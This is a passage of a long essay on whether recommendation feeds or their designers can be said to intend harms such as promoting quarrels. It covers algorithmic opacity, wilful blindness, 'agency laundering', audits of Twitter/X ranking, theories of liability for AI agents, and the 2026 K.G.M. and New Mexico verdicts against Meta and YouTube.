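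A platform could say the same about post B, the quarrel at the top of the feed. It told the system to increase comments, nobody mentioned quarrels, and nobody could have discovered by reading the model that it would promote them.

But Bathaee's definition of a black box combines not knowing how a system works with not being able to predict what it will do, and people often face the first problem without the second. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, but they could predict its effects because they had watched patients take it.

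### Knowing what a feed does without knowing how

The designer's surprise is a good defence for the first crash but a poor one for the fifth, if he has noticed that prices tend to collapse after a burst of retweets and has left the program running.

Platforms can learn faster than he did by running A/B tests. Suppose a company tests a change to its recommender, labels a large sample of the posts shown to each group, and finds that quarrels make up 4% of what the control group saw and 7% of what the test group saw. It now knows that the change promotes quarrels, even if no one can explain any of the recommender's predictions. Facebook's researchers similarly counted reactions to learn which posts attracted angry ones.

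Bathaee distinguishes between strong and weak black boxes. With a strong one, nobody can find out which information mattered to a decision, even by experimenting on the system afterwards, whereas experiments on a weak one yield a rough ranking of what mattered. A feed with a value model is easier to study than a weak black box in one respect, because its last step is a formula. Engineers can lower the weight on comments and see which posts move. They can foresee that posts like B will rise even if they never learn why the model predicts that this particular user will comment on B.

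A test result establishes only knowledge. That is enough for oblique intention and for intent in American tort law, which Bathaee notes covers anyone who is substantially certain of a result. It is not enough under the market-manipulation laws he discusses, where courts have asked for a "conscious object" of influencing prices. At least for feeds, though, opacity isn't the main obstacle to proving such an aim, since even a legible weight on comments doesn't show that anyone meant to cause quarrels.

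Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. Where software merely helps a person decide, he would mostly keep the existing legal tests. Where it acts on its own, liability would depend on how transparent it is, what limits its makers set and how closely they monitored it. Monitoring matters most for a feed, because a company learns from its tests only about what it chooses to measure.

### Deciding not to look

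A company could avoid learning whether its recommender causes quarrels by leaving them out of its test reports. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat people who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they had known it. Courts have applied this doctrine to drug couriers who chose not to open the suitcases they carried.

The US Supreme Court set out a test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. Under the test, a defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Carelessness or knowingly running a risk isn't enough.

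By that standard, a team is wilfully blind if it strongly suspects that its comment weight promotes quarrels and deletes the quarrel count from its reports to avoid seeing it. A team that never thought to count quarrels isn't wilfully blind, even if it was careless. Real cases will often be less clear. For example, an analyst might suggest measuring quarrels and a manager might reply that other things are more urgent to measure, which may well be true. An investigator would still need emails and witnesses to establish what the manager suspected. Wilful blindness also substitutes only for knowledge, so a company doesn't make quarrels its aim by avoiding evidence of them.

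### Blaming the algorithm

Even a company with nothing to hide may find it convenient to answer questions about its feed by talking about the software. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes one way this can be wrong. In its example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish phlogiston studies. She could do it herself, but to avoid a row she appoints a committee of people she knows will vote for abolition. When the phlogiston scholars complain, she tells them it was the committee's decision, so they ask the committee for its reasons and never learn the chair's.

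On their definition, an agent launders her agency if she

1. is morally responsible for some area,
2. gives another person or process a causal part in it,
3. credits that person or process with qualities such as neutrality or reliability,
4. thereby obscures her own causal part, and
5. as a result fails to account adequately for what happens.

The fifth condition protects honest delegation. If the chair had appointed a committee because she believes departments should govern themselves, she would have to explain only that reason to her colleagues, even if she had guessed how the vote would go.

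Rubel and colleagues' main real-world example is from 2017, when ProPublica found that Facebook's automated system would sell advertisements aimed at users in a category called "Jew hater" and suggested other categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook explained that algorithms had built the categories from what users typed in their profiles. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, said the company "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues think this was no doubt true, but they still call the response laundering because it didn't explain why Facebook had chosen to sell advertising with so little human checking.

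Uber's app tells drivers when they are close to an earnings goal, which keeps them on the road, and Uber says openly that this is what the reminders are for. It was less open about its prompts about "surge" prices. Uber designed the surge periods and used them to get drivers to work, but Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price."

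Rubel and colleagues point out that Facebook could have laundered its agency whether it knew about the problem or was merely negligent, so laundering isn't evidence that the launderer intended the harm. The charge therefore doesn't support the claim that designers intend what their systems do, but it does explain why "we can't say how the model works" is such an unsatisfying answer. People who ask about a feed full of quarrels mostly want to know why the company rewards comments and what its tests showed, and the company can answer both without understanding the model. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (2023), the legal scholar Daria Kim raises a similar worry about the courts, arguing that calling AI "autonomous" and "unexplainable" can mislead lawyers about tort law, where the main difficulty is that many people's conduct contributes to one harm.

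### Three sources of opacity

How much of this ignorance anyone could remove depends on where it comes from. Jenna Burrell, who found the research behind Facebook's points scale so thin, has distinguished three sources. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) summarises them, the operators may conceal how a system works, most people may lack the expertise to understand it, or algorithms may handle the world in ways that don't match human thinking. Burrell links the third to scale, meaning the huge amounts of data and the many interacting parts that make such systems useful. Chesterman, in *AI’s “Black Box” Problem*, makes a similar division and suggests a remedy for each kind. Applied to a feed, they look roughly like this:

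| Source | Example in a feed | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Weights, test results and emails that the company keeps to itself | A court order |
| Lack of expertise | Published code that most users can't read | Experts who can explain it |
| Scale | A model that draws on thousands of past actions at once | New kinds of explanation, or perhaps nothing |

Chesterman says that if the third kind of opacity can't be removed, we may have to accept that some decisions have no explanation, or else not let machines make them.

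The first row contains almost everything an investigator would need to judge the designers. The public learned about Facebook's angry reaction from leaked documents, and nobody had to decode a neural network. These systems are known as black boxes because of their scale. Scale matters much more for the claim that the system itself has intentions than for judging the designers, because finding out whether a model represents quarrels at all requires examining its internal workings.

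### What X published

X has twice tried to be open about its recommender system. The code it released in 2023, when it was still Twitter, showed what kinds of engagement its models predicted. In April of that year there were ten, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). But without the trained models and the data, a reader couldn't tell which tweets Twitter expected to get replies.

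The code released in January 2026 has fewer hand-written rules. Like the earlier release, it leaves out the records of users' behaviour from which the model has mostly learned. Readers also couldn't learn from any code which changes X tested and rejected, or why.

Replacing rules with a learned model also changes what published code can reveal about its designers. Suppose a feed's code contains a line that doubles the score of any post with a photo. Anyone who reads that line knows that somebody favoured photos, and can ask why. Similarly, the programmer in *Coscia* could testify about decoys because he had written them. If the feed's engineers then delete the line and let a model learn from past clicks, photos may stay at the top because users click on them, but no line of code favours them and perhaps no employee does either. X claims to have removed every hand-engineered feature. To the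 extent that this is true, the code is worse evidence of what anyone at X was trying to do.

The designers still make choices, but earlier in the process. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* lists data selection, design, training, testing and tuning among the steps that people control. Choosing to train a model on whether users replied, rather than on whether they were later glad they had, shapes a feed at least as much as a rule about photos does. That choice may appear in the code only as a variable name.

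Publication has its own side effects. An author who reads that a reply counts for ten times as much as a like has a new reason to write post B. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) thinks that transparency can even be a form of manipulation. Klenk starts from Wang's argument about the FICO credit score, which over 90% of American lenders use. People know that the score rewards prompt payment. Wang argues that they come to see its standards as natural, stop asking whether the score is fair, and become disciplined borrowers from whom lenders profit. Wang considers this manipulative because it exploits a vulnerability.

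Klenk agrees that transparency can be manipulative, but not because it exploits people's tendency to treat norms as objective. He replies that this tendency is an ordinary human habit, and that exploiting vulnerabilities isn't what makes influence manipulative. On his indifference view, transparency is manipulative when whoever discloses the information doesn't care whether it reveals reasons to users. A platform could therefore manipulate users by publishing accurate code only because openness makes it look trustworthy. Whether X did this is another question about intention that no one can answer from its code. Its release was too incomplete to keep Elon Musk's promise of predictable feeds, but it might have been either an honest first step or an empty gesture.

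### Why Alice saw the party photos

Opacity seems at first to support the view that a feed's purpose lies in its objective. When nobody can follow how the model works, the metric is the one part of the system that can be stated in a sentence, and it predicts a good deal of what the feed does. Someone who knows that a feed maximises comments can expect it to rank posts that attract comments higher.

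Pepp and co-authors' definition of manipulation also requires that the feed's tendency to influence people partly explain why it behaves as it does. Graff objects that with complex learning systems such explanations are "often impossible to give". In his story about Alice, who buys concert tickets after seeing photos of her friends at parties, he can tell us that the algorithm has learned that this sequence works, but in real life we would see only the photos and the advertisement. Graff thinks the company should still be open to criticism when nobody can explain its algorithm. He would ask instead whether the company predictably put its users' autonomy at risk when it could have refrained.

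Pepp and co-authors may not need to explain Alice's evening in particular. Their definition refers to a tendency to influence her or others "relevantly like" her, and a tendency is a fact about many cases. Epidemiologists can explain why smokers get more lung cancer than other people without knowing which smokers would have escaped it if they hadn't smoked.

Something similar is possible for a feed. Suppose that 30 of every 100 users like Alice see party photos just before a concert advertisement. Engineers retrain the system on data in which the photos no longer make anyone more likely to buy tickets, and the number falls to 18. The photos' effect on ticket sales therefore explains 12 of the 30 cases, and the engineers can work this out without inspecting the model's internals. But no one can tell whether Alice was one of the 12 or one of the 18 who would have seen the photos anyway.

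So a population-level explanation would be enough for a regulator who wants to know what keeps a pattern in place, but not for Alice if she wanted to prove that the feed had manipulated her. Graff is right about single cases, but he gives up on patterns too early. In practice, only the company can retrain its system, so outsiders have to rely on comparing feeds.

### Measuring live feeds

The most careful comparison of this kind is probably the one Milli and colleagues made in February 2023. They recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. Comparing the two lists matters because a user who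 follows angry people might see an angry feed however the tweets are ranked.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets typically vary), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side. They liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but liked the political ones less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so it did more to raise that metric than to give people what they said they wanted.

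When the researchers re-sorted the same tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. But most of the hostility that disappeared was aimed at the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what users say they want might therefore have unintended effects too.

This audit shows what the ranking promoted, but not why. Hostile tweets may have risen because hostility attracts replies, or because accounts that get replies for other reasons are also hostile. The audit also covered only a single period and a fairly young and Democratic group of volunteers.

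*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X in the summer of 2024 that came closer to the reasons. A browser extension rearranged participants' feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts down for some participants and adding extra ones for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. In all, 1,256 people finished the study. *Science* published a later version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

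The table gives the differences from the control groups, all on scales of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Flagged posts pushed down | Flagged posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The researchers compare the changes in warmth after the study to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The effects on emotions had faded by the final survey.

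The engagement figures are more relevant to the question of purpose. People whose feeds lost most of the flagged posts visited X about as often as others, and their rates of sharing and liking posts didn't differ significantly. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but flagged posts got no more than moderate political ones. If that is right, an engagement objective may lift hostile posts only because they are political, and their hostility would be a by-product. This is somewhat at odds with the 2023 audit, in which the ranking favoured angrier political tweets. The null results aren't strong either, since sharing and liking did change slightly in the expected direction, and a larger study might confirm those changes.

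The experiment also weakens any claim by X that it doesn't know how many hostile posts its feeds contain. A university team labelled such posts in users' feeds within about three seconds of loading, so X could presumably count them.

In a third study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The study had 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia. Those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions. According to a quoted passage from the paper, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Neither switching to the ranked feed nor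 switching away from it significantly changed people's party or their hostility towards the other side.

Moving people the other way, off the ranked feed, had little effect on their opinions. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and those who left it kept following them. A company that runs an A/B test by switching ranking off for some long-standing users, and sees no change in their politics, could therefore wrongly conclude that ranking never had any effect. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had switched the algorithm off and found no political effects.

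Not every feed has shown effects like these. In the experiments reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, YouTube-style recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions, though participants chose only a handful of videos.

The researchers also found that X's ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news media. The owner's politics could explain that result, but it could be explained equally well by conservative activists writing posts that got more engagement in 2023. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), by Paul Bouchaud and co-authors, found that for 51 far-left users the ranking amplified far-left accounts they followed by about 22%. That looks more like a system matching each user's taste than one favoring a particular party, although the group was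 small and the margin of error ran from 5% to 43%. An investigator would need information that X keeps secret to settle whether anyone wanted the conservative tilt.

### Guessing at the system's goals

Opacity makes the intentional stance attractive. A user who can't see the ranking formula, but finds a quarrel at the top of her feed every morning, can predict tomorrow's feed quite well by assuming that it wants her to argue. An engineer who can see the weights doesn't need that assumption. If a system had goals whenever attributing goals to it was the observer's best available way of predicting it, this feed would have a goal relative to the user but not to the engineer, and hiding the code would be enough to give it one.

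Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. He argued that they would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that a stockbroker wanted to buy shares. The pattern is that she would place her order by telephone, by letter or in person, depending on what was available. A feed might show a similar pattern if it kept finding new ways to produce the same result whenever engineers blocked an old one.

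But that is evidence about behaviour under changed conditions, and outsiders see very little of it. A single user sees one feed, in which quarrels might reflect only whom she follows. Milli and colleagues could rule that out. But none of the three studies on Twitter and X set out to change the users and see how the ranking responded, as the counterfactual tests of intention require. Piccardi and colleagues changed what X's users saw after X had ranked it, and measured the users. If they had also tracked whether X's ranking began placing hostile posts higher to make up for the ones their extension moved down, they would have learned something about the system's goals.

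Even then, a change in the ranking might only have meant that X's model was fitting new clicks. To distinguish that from steering, someone would have to find users whom hostile posts no longer provoke and check whether the feed stops showing them such posts. X could do this with an A/B test and the records it already has.

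## Whether blame and liability need an intention

X could run that test, but few people who believe a feed has harmed them will ever see such a result. If they had to prove what somebody intended before anyone could be held responsible, most of them would fail. A careless driver has to pay for the injuries she causes even if she didn't intend them, and some philosophers and lawyers would treat platforms in much the same way. They would ask whether the company took a risk with other people that it should not have taken, instead of looking for the intention behind post B, the quarrel at the top of the feed.

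### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this worry in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that when an ordinary machine causes an accident, the operator is responsible if she misused it, and the manufacturer is responsible if it didn't work as described in the manual. Both judgements assume that somebody could predict and control what the machine did. But a machine that keeps learning follows rules that its maker didn't write and may not be able to read. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for its actions, so we must either give these machines up or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

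The argument works quite well for a single evening, because nobody at the company could have predicted that this user would see post B on Tuesday. It works badly for a pattern that lasts for months, because the company chooses the metric, sees the test results and decides each day to keep the system running. The company can also change the feed at any time, whereas the maker of a learning robot may lose control of it once it is sold.

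Part of the gap remains, because even a careful team might have been surprised when the imaginary Instagram engineer's system first promoted calls for insurrection. If so, nobody intended the result or was negligent, and a person hurt in those first weeks could recover damages only under strict liability, which would settle who pays without showing that anyone had done wrong.

### Risking people's autonomy

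Graff found no intention that he could confidently assign to the company, its staff or the algorithm, so he proposes judging influence without one. On his "autonomy risk view", online influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. He means "wrong" in the sense that this counts against the influence, though a large enough benefit might still justify it. He compares the platform to a housing company whose neglected building collapses on the tenants, which is in the wrong whatever it intended.

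He sets two conditions for an autonomous life, both matters of degree. A person must be able to act for good reasons, and her decisions must fit her wider commitments. Alice, who bought concert tickets after her feed showed her party photos, may meet the first condition but fall short of the second. Suppose she had decided to spend her evenings learning French. A concert is a good reason to go out, but the feed offered it when she felt insecure. One such evening hardly matters, but if it happens whenever she logs in, she may never learn French and may come to doubt that she is the sort of person who would.

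Graff argues that a platform can be blamed for getting in the way of Alice's French even though it doesn't know about it, because the company can predict the general effect from two facts about its algorithm. First, the algorithm plays on any mood that raises the metric, whereas a decent friend would do so only for a reason he thought important. Second, it is good at detecting moods from signs such as clicks and cursor movements. According to a document leaked in 2017, Facebook could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements.

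Nys and Engelen object that views like this one assume people would have acted rationally without the influence, when often they would not have. Graff answers that the feed only has to make matters substantially worse, and nobody has to show that it harmed Alice in particular. An employer who exposes workers to asbestos wrongs them even if we never learn which of their cancers it caused.

The comparison with asbestos also shows that his view still needs evidence of how much feeds raise the risk of harm. Epidemiologists know roughly how much asbestos raises the rate of cancer, while Graff offers his examples as illustrations and grants that the research on social media and self-esteem is somewhat inconclusive. A feed in date order would have shown Alice party photos too. Since a company can nearly always refrain from ranking posts in a given way, his second condition excludes very little,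 and the outcome depends almost entirely on the size of the risk and what we compare it with. In the case of quarrels, his view covers a user whom the feed keeps drawing into arguments she would rather avoid, but not the harm to a neighbour who never opens the app.

### Agents without intentions

Two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin (2024), reach a similar position from legal doctrine in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They point out that many rules make liability depend on a state of mind, so if AI programs have no intentions, a company could escape those rules by replacing a person with a program. They would treat the program as a legal agent, which acts on behalf of a principal, and hold the principal responsible. A company would be responsible for what the program does on its behalf, for designing or training it carelessly, and for offering it to the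 public when a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm.

Ayres and Balkin would apply to programs two methods that courts already use when they can't tell what a person was thinking. A court can ascribe an intention to the person regardless of her actual thoughts, or it can ignore her thoughts and compare her conduct with that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that a program intends the "reasonable and foreseeable consequences" of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human defendant, they would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program.

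Under the first method, a court would treat a feed that maximises comments as intending quarrels if quarrels were foreseeable. Ayres and Balkin support this with a rule from an influential summary of American tort law, but that rule is much narrower. It treats people as having desired a result only if they knew it was certain or substantially certain, and many foreseeable results are far from certain. The second method seems better because it covers the same defendants without pretending that the program intended anything.

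Ayres and Balkin also explain why courts so often consider a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker understood the effect of his words well enough to be at least reckless. Without such a rule, people might keep quiet for fear of saying something criminal by mistake. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to programs, because a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

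But by Ayres and Balkin's own account, the humans behind a program are always the ones held liable, and fear of liability can make them restrict too much speech. A company that fears lawsuits over quarrels might rank all political posts lower, including the sensible ones. They do consider readers' right to receive ideas, and reply that speech gets the same protection whether a court starts from the speaker or the listener. That reply doesn't address a company's incentive to be overcautious. Their examples are defamatory chatbots and copyright, where the program writes the text, and the problem is more serious for a feed made up of other people's speech.

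A standard of reasonable care can be put into numbers. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a platform could switch off autoplay at night for its 10 million users under 16, at a cost of $2 million a year in lost advertising. Suppose this would spare one in 100,000 of them, or 100 children, a harm that a court would value at $50,000 each. Under a formula that compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, leaving autoplay on would be negligent, because $2 million would prevent $5 million of harm. This would be so even if everyone at the company wanted the children to sleep well. If the precaution cost $8 million instead, the formula would excuse the company, even if a manager had written that she liked the idea of exhausted children. The second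 verdict seems incomplete because it ignores her attitude to the harm.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep intention and apply it to machines. They point to experiments in which AI agents held on to goals and formed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. A ranking formula that adds up predicted likes would presumably score lower on these factors than the agents in those experiments.

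### Why it still matters what somebody meant

Oliver Wendell Holmes observed in 1881 that even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked. A platform that spreads quarrels among its users on purpose is using them, and most people would consider that a graver wrong than carelessly spreading identical quarrels through bad testing. Punishment that ignored this difference would be too harsh on the careless platform or too mild on the deliberate one.

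Intention also helps to predict what happens after an intervention. Suppose a regulator bans autoplay at night on two platforms whose young users lose the same amount of sleep. The company running the first had never considered their sleep. It complies, and the children sleep more. The company running the second had been trying to keep them up, and within a month it is sending notifications at midnight instead. If the regulator had known about that aim, she would have limited night use rather than banning one feature. The same reasoning applies to a system that intends something in Ward and colleagues' sense, because blocking one of its means gives it a reason to find another.

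The regulator will learn the second platform's aim by watching what it does next, as someone who wants to drop intention could argue, but users will get another month of midnight notifications before she does. The case for dropping intention is stronger for compensation, because the injured person needs the money whatever the company was trying to do.

### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

In spring 2026 a Los Angeles jury had to decide first on negligence and then on something closer to intention. The plaintiff, whom court documents call K.G.M., was 20. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and said she had been on social media "all day long" as a child. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* describes a month of evidence, including testimony from Mark Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. TikTok and Snap, which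 K.G.M. had also sued, settled before the trial.

Her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications, which they said the companies had designed to "hook" young users. They also used company documents and witnesses to argue that both companies knew of the danger, according to the law blog Product Law Perspective (2026). Meta answered that K.G.M.'s troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube compared itself to television and said she had averaged one minute a day on Shorts, its section with an endless feed.

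After more than 40 hours of discussion, the jury found against both companies on 25 March. It awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% from Meta and 30% from YouTube, and $3 million in punitive damages. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* lists the punitive damages as $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from Google, YouTube's owner. Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question about negligence and failure to warn.

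The trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to show what similar claims might be worth. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports more than 3,300 related cases in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court. If all of them ended with the same award, which is very unlikely, the total would be about $34 billion.

### What the jurors decided

The jurors recorded their decision about Meta on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), and none of the seven questions they answered concerns intention. They found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram and that this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that Meta knew or should reasonably have known of a danger to minors and that it failed to give an adequate warning. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP's blog reports that the jury found the companies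 "knew their design choices were likely dangerous". But the jurors could have answered yes to the question about knowledge without agreeing that Meta knew, because it was enough that Meta should have known. Graff uses nearly the same words for his imaginary platform.

For punitive damages, the jurors also had to find clear and convincing evidence that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", and they did so on a separate form, also headed *Verdict Form*. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* (2023), a model jury instruction that judges can adapt, defines these technical terms roughly as follows.

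| Finding | What the plaintiff has to prove | Intention to harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Malice, first kind | The defendant meant to cause injury | Yes |
| Malice, second kind | Despicable conduct, in knowing disregard of other people's rights or safety | No |
| Oppression | Despicable conduct that caused cruel and unjust hardship, in knowing disregard of the plaintiff's rights | No |
| Fraud | Deliberate lying about an important fact, or hiding it, in order to harm | Yes |

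A defendant shows knowing disregard of safety if it is aware of the "probable dangerous consequences" of its conduct and deliberately fails to avoid them. In law, this is a serious form of recklessness, but it ranks below oblique intention, which requires near certainty.

A single yes on the form therefore doesn't show whether the jury found an intention to harm K.G.M. The form joins malice, oppression and fraud with "or" and has one box for all three. The Lanier Law Firm's *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*, by the lawyers who tried the case for her, reports that the jury found "malice, oppression, and fraud", and The Washington Times (2026) used the same words. That wording would mean the jury found an intention to harm, because fraud includes one. The firm also describes the award as a punishment for "deliberately designing" addictive platforms, a claim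 the jurors never had to accept in those terms.

The June ruling on the companies' motions supports the milder reading. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), Judge Carolyn Kuhl upheld the punitive award against Meta because of evidence of a "willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users". She also found evidence that YouTube had put its profits ahead of safety. The center represents K.G.M. and chose the quotations, but it quotes no finding of intended harm, even though such a finding would have suited it better.

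The model instruction also requires the jury to find that an officer, a director or a "managing agent" committed the misconduct, authorised it, or learned of it and approved it afterwards. A managing agent is an employee whose decisions ultimately determine company policy. An engineer who adjusts a weight would seldom qualify, but an executive who chooses the metric probably would. Later approval fits managers who keep a ranking after researchers report what it does, as Facebook's did after its 2018 change. A California court has held that a company can't approve something it doesn't know about, so knowledge split between analysts and engineers, with nobody connecting it, would probably not be enough. California therefore applies a version of the designers' view to its most severe civil penalty, but counts only designers with power in the company.

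### A verdict about scrolling

The jury held two companies responsible for what learning systems did to a child, but the verdict does not answer Matthias, because the jury instructions kept most of the systems' learning out of the case. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the instruction that neither company could be liable for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. They could be liable only for harm caused by a feature or activity that was part of the platform's design or operation.

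The distinction comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Under it, the jury could hold Instagram liable for infinite scroll but not for putting a particular post at the top of the feed. K.G.M. did tell the court that recommendations had harmed her, along with beauty filters and notifications, and the boundary between recommending posts and operating a feed isn't sharp. Still, people decided to add infinite scroll and autoplay, so these features raise few of the difficulties about intention that a learned ranking does.

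Critics of the verdict think that the boundary between design and content doesn't exist. Goldman (2026), in *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction Bellwether Trial*, calls it "illusory" because social media consist of other people's posts, and their design consists of editorial decisions about how to present them. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick imagines Instagram with the same endless scroll, autoplay and notifications, but with nothing to watch except paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted, so the content must be doing the harm.

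The thought experiment shows that the content is necessary, but not that the design makes no difference. A pool owner can be negligent for leaving a full pool unfenced, even though nobody would drown in it if it were empty. For negligence, the relevant comparison is between the feed K.G.M. had and one with the same videos and a stopping point. In reply to both critics, Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* likens the endless feed to a slot machine, whose occasional rewards encourage overuse whatever the posts are about. That is plausible, although Goldman could fairly reply that the arrangement of a page may be speech, unlike a pool fence.

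Goldman also questions causation. K.G.M.'s life was "full of trauma", he says, and there was some evidence that social media had helped her cope. The jury only had to find that design was a substantial factor, so the companies could be liable even if her home life did more damage. But most future plaintiffs will also have had other troubles. He adds that any redesign will affect people who benefit from these services and had no voice at the trial. Learned Hand's formula includes these users' losses in the burden of a precaution, but a jury that has listened to one injured person for weeks may not give them much weight.

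Calvert also quotes the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who points out that novels and television series use cliffhangers to keep people reading and watching. This is a good objection to any argument that infers blame from intention alone. A novelist who ends a chapter with a cliffhanger intends to keep her reader up, and nobody thinks she has wronged him. If anything distinguishes the platforms, it is how much harm they risk, what they knew about that harm and how young some of their users are.

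On 9 June, Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her finding that Instagram's design features harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Google and Meta said they would appeal.

### The New Mexico verdict

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury took less than a day to find Meta liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era of Social Media Platform Liability* (2026) reports that the state used internal messages to show Meta had repeatedly ignored warnings. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations.

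Knowledge was more prominent here than in the Los Angeles negligence questions. FOX 13's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that jurors found Meta had "knowingly" harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. If so, the finding fits oblique intention better than direct intention, and much of it concerns what Meta told the public. A company can deliberately mislead people about a feed without having built it to harm them.

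The state also claimed in this case that Instagram's algorithms had suggested the accounts of would-be abusers to children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*. It is unlikely that anyone at Meta wanted that. A model that matches people by what they look at could make the suggestion without representing either person as an adult or a child, let alone as an abuser or a victim. But a company that has been warned about such matches can no longer call them a surprise. In a second stage of the case, due to begin on 4 May, a judge alone was to consider whether Meta had created a public nuisance and had to pay for programmes to repair the harm. The state also wanted an order making Meta verify users' ages and remove predators.

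Masnick objects to both verdicts because he thinks courts will apply the same theory to small forums and websites, which also have to choose an order for their posts. Negligence law can take account of size, since a volunteer who runs a forum can't reasonably afford the testing Meta can, but this helps her little if she has to prove it at a trial.

### Whose expression a feed is

American courts have also treated feeds as a free speech issue, and in those cases companies have a reason to claim an intention. The First Amendment protects expression, so a platform that wants its protection benefits from presenting its ranking as its own message.

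In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate and arrange posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to include and how to order them. She did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave.

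Justice Amy Coney Barrett took up that exception in a separate opinion. She doubted whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when an algorithm simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, or when a company hands moderation to an AI tool and leaves the tool to work out what counts as hateful. This makes the designers' view of intention a condition for protection. A rule against hateful posts expresses something that people at the company think, but a weight of 15 on comments may express only that the company likes comments, and the rise of post B may not express anything the company thinks.

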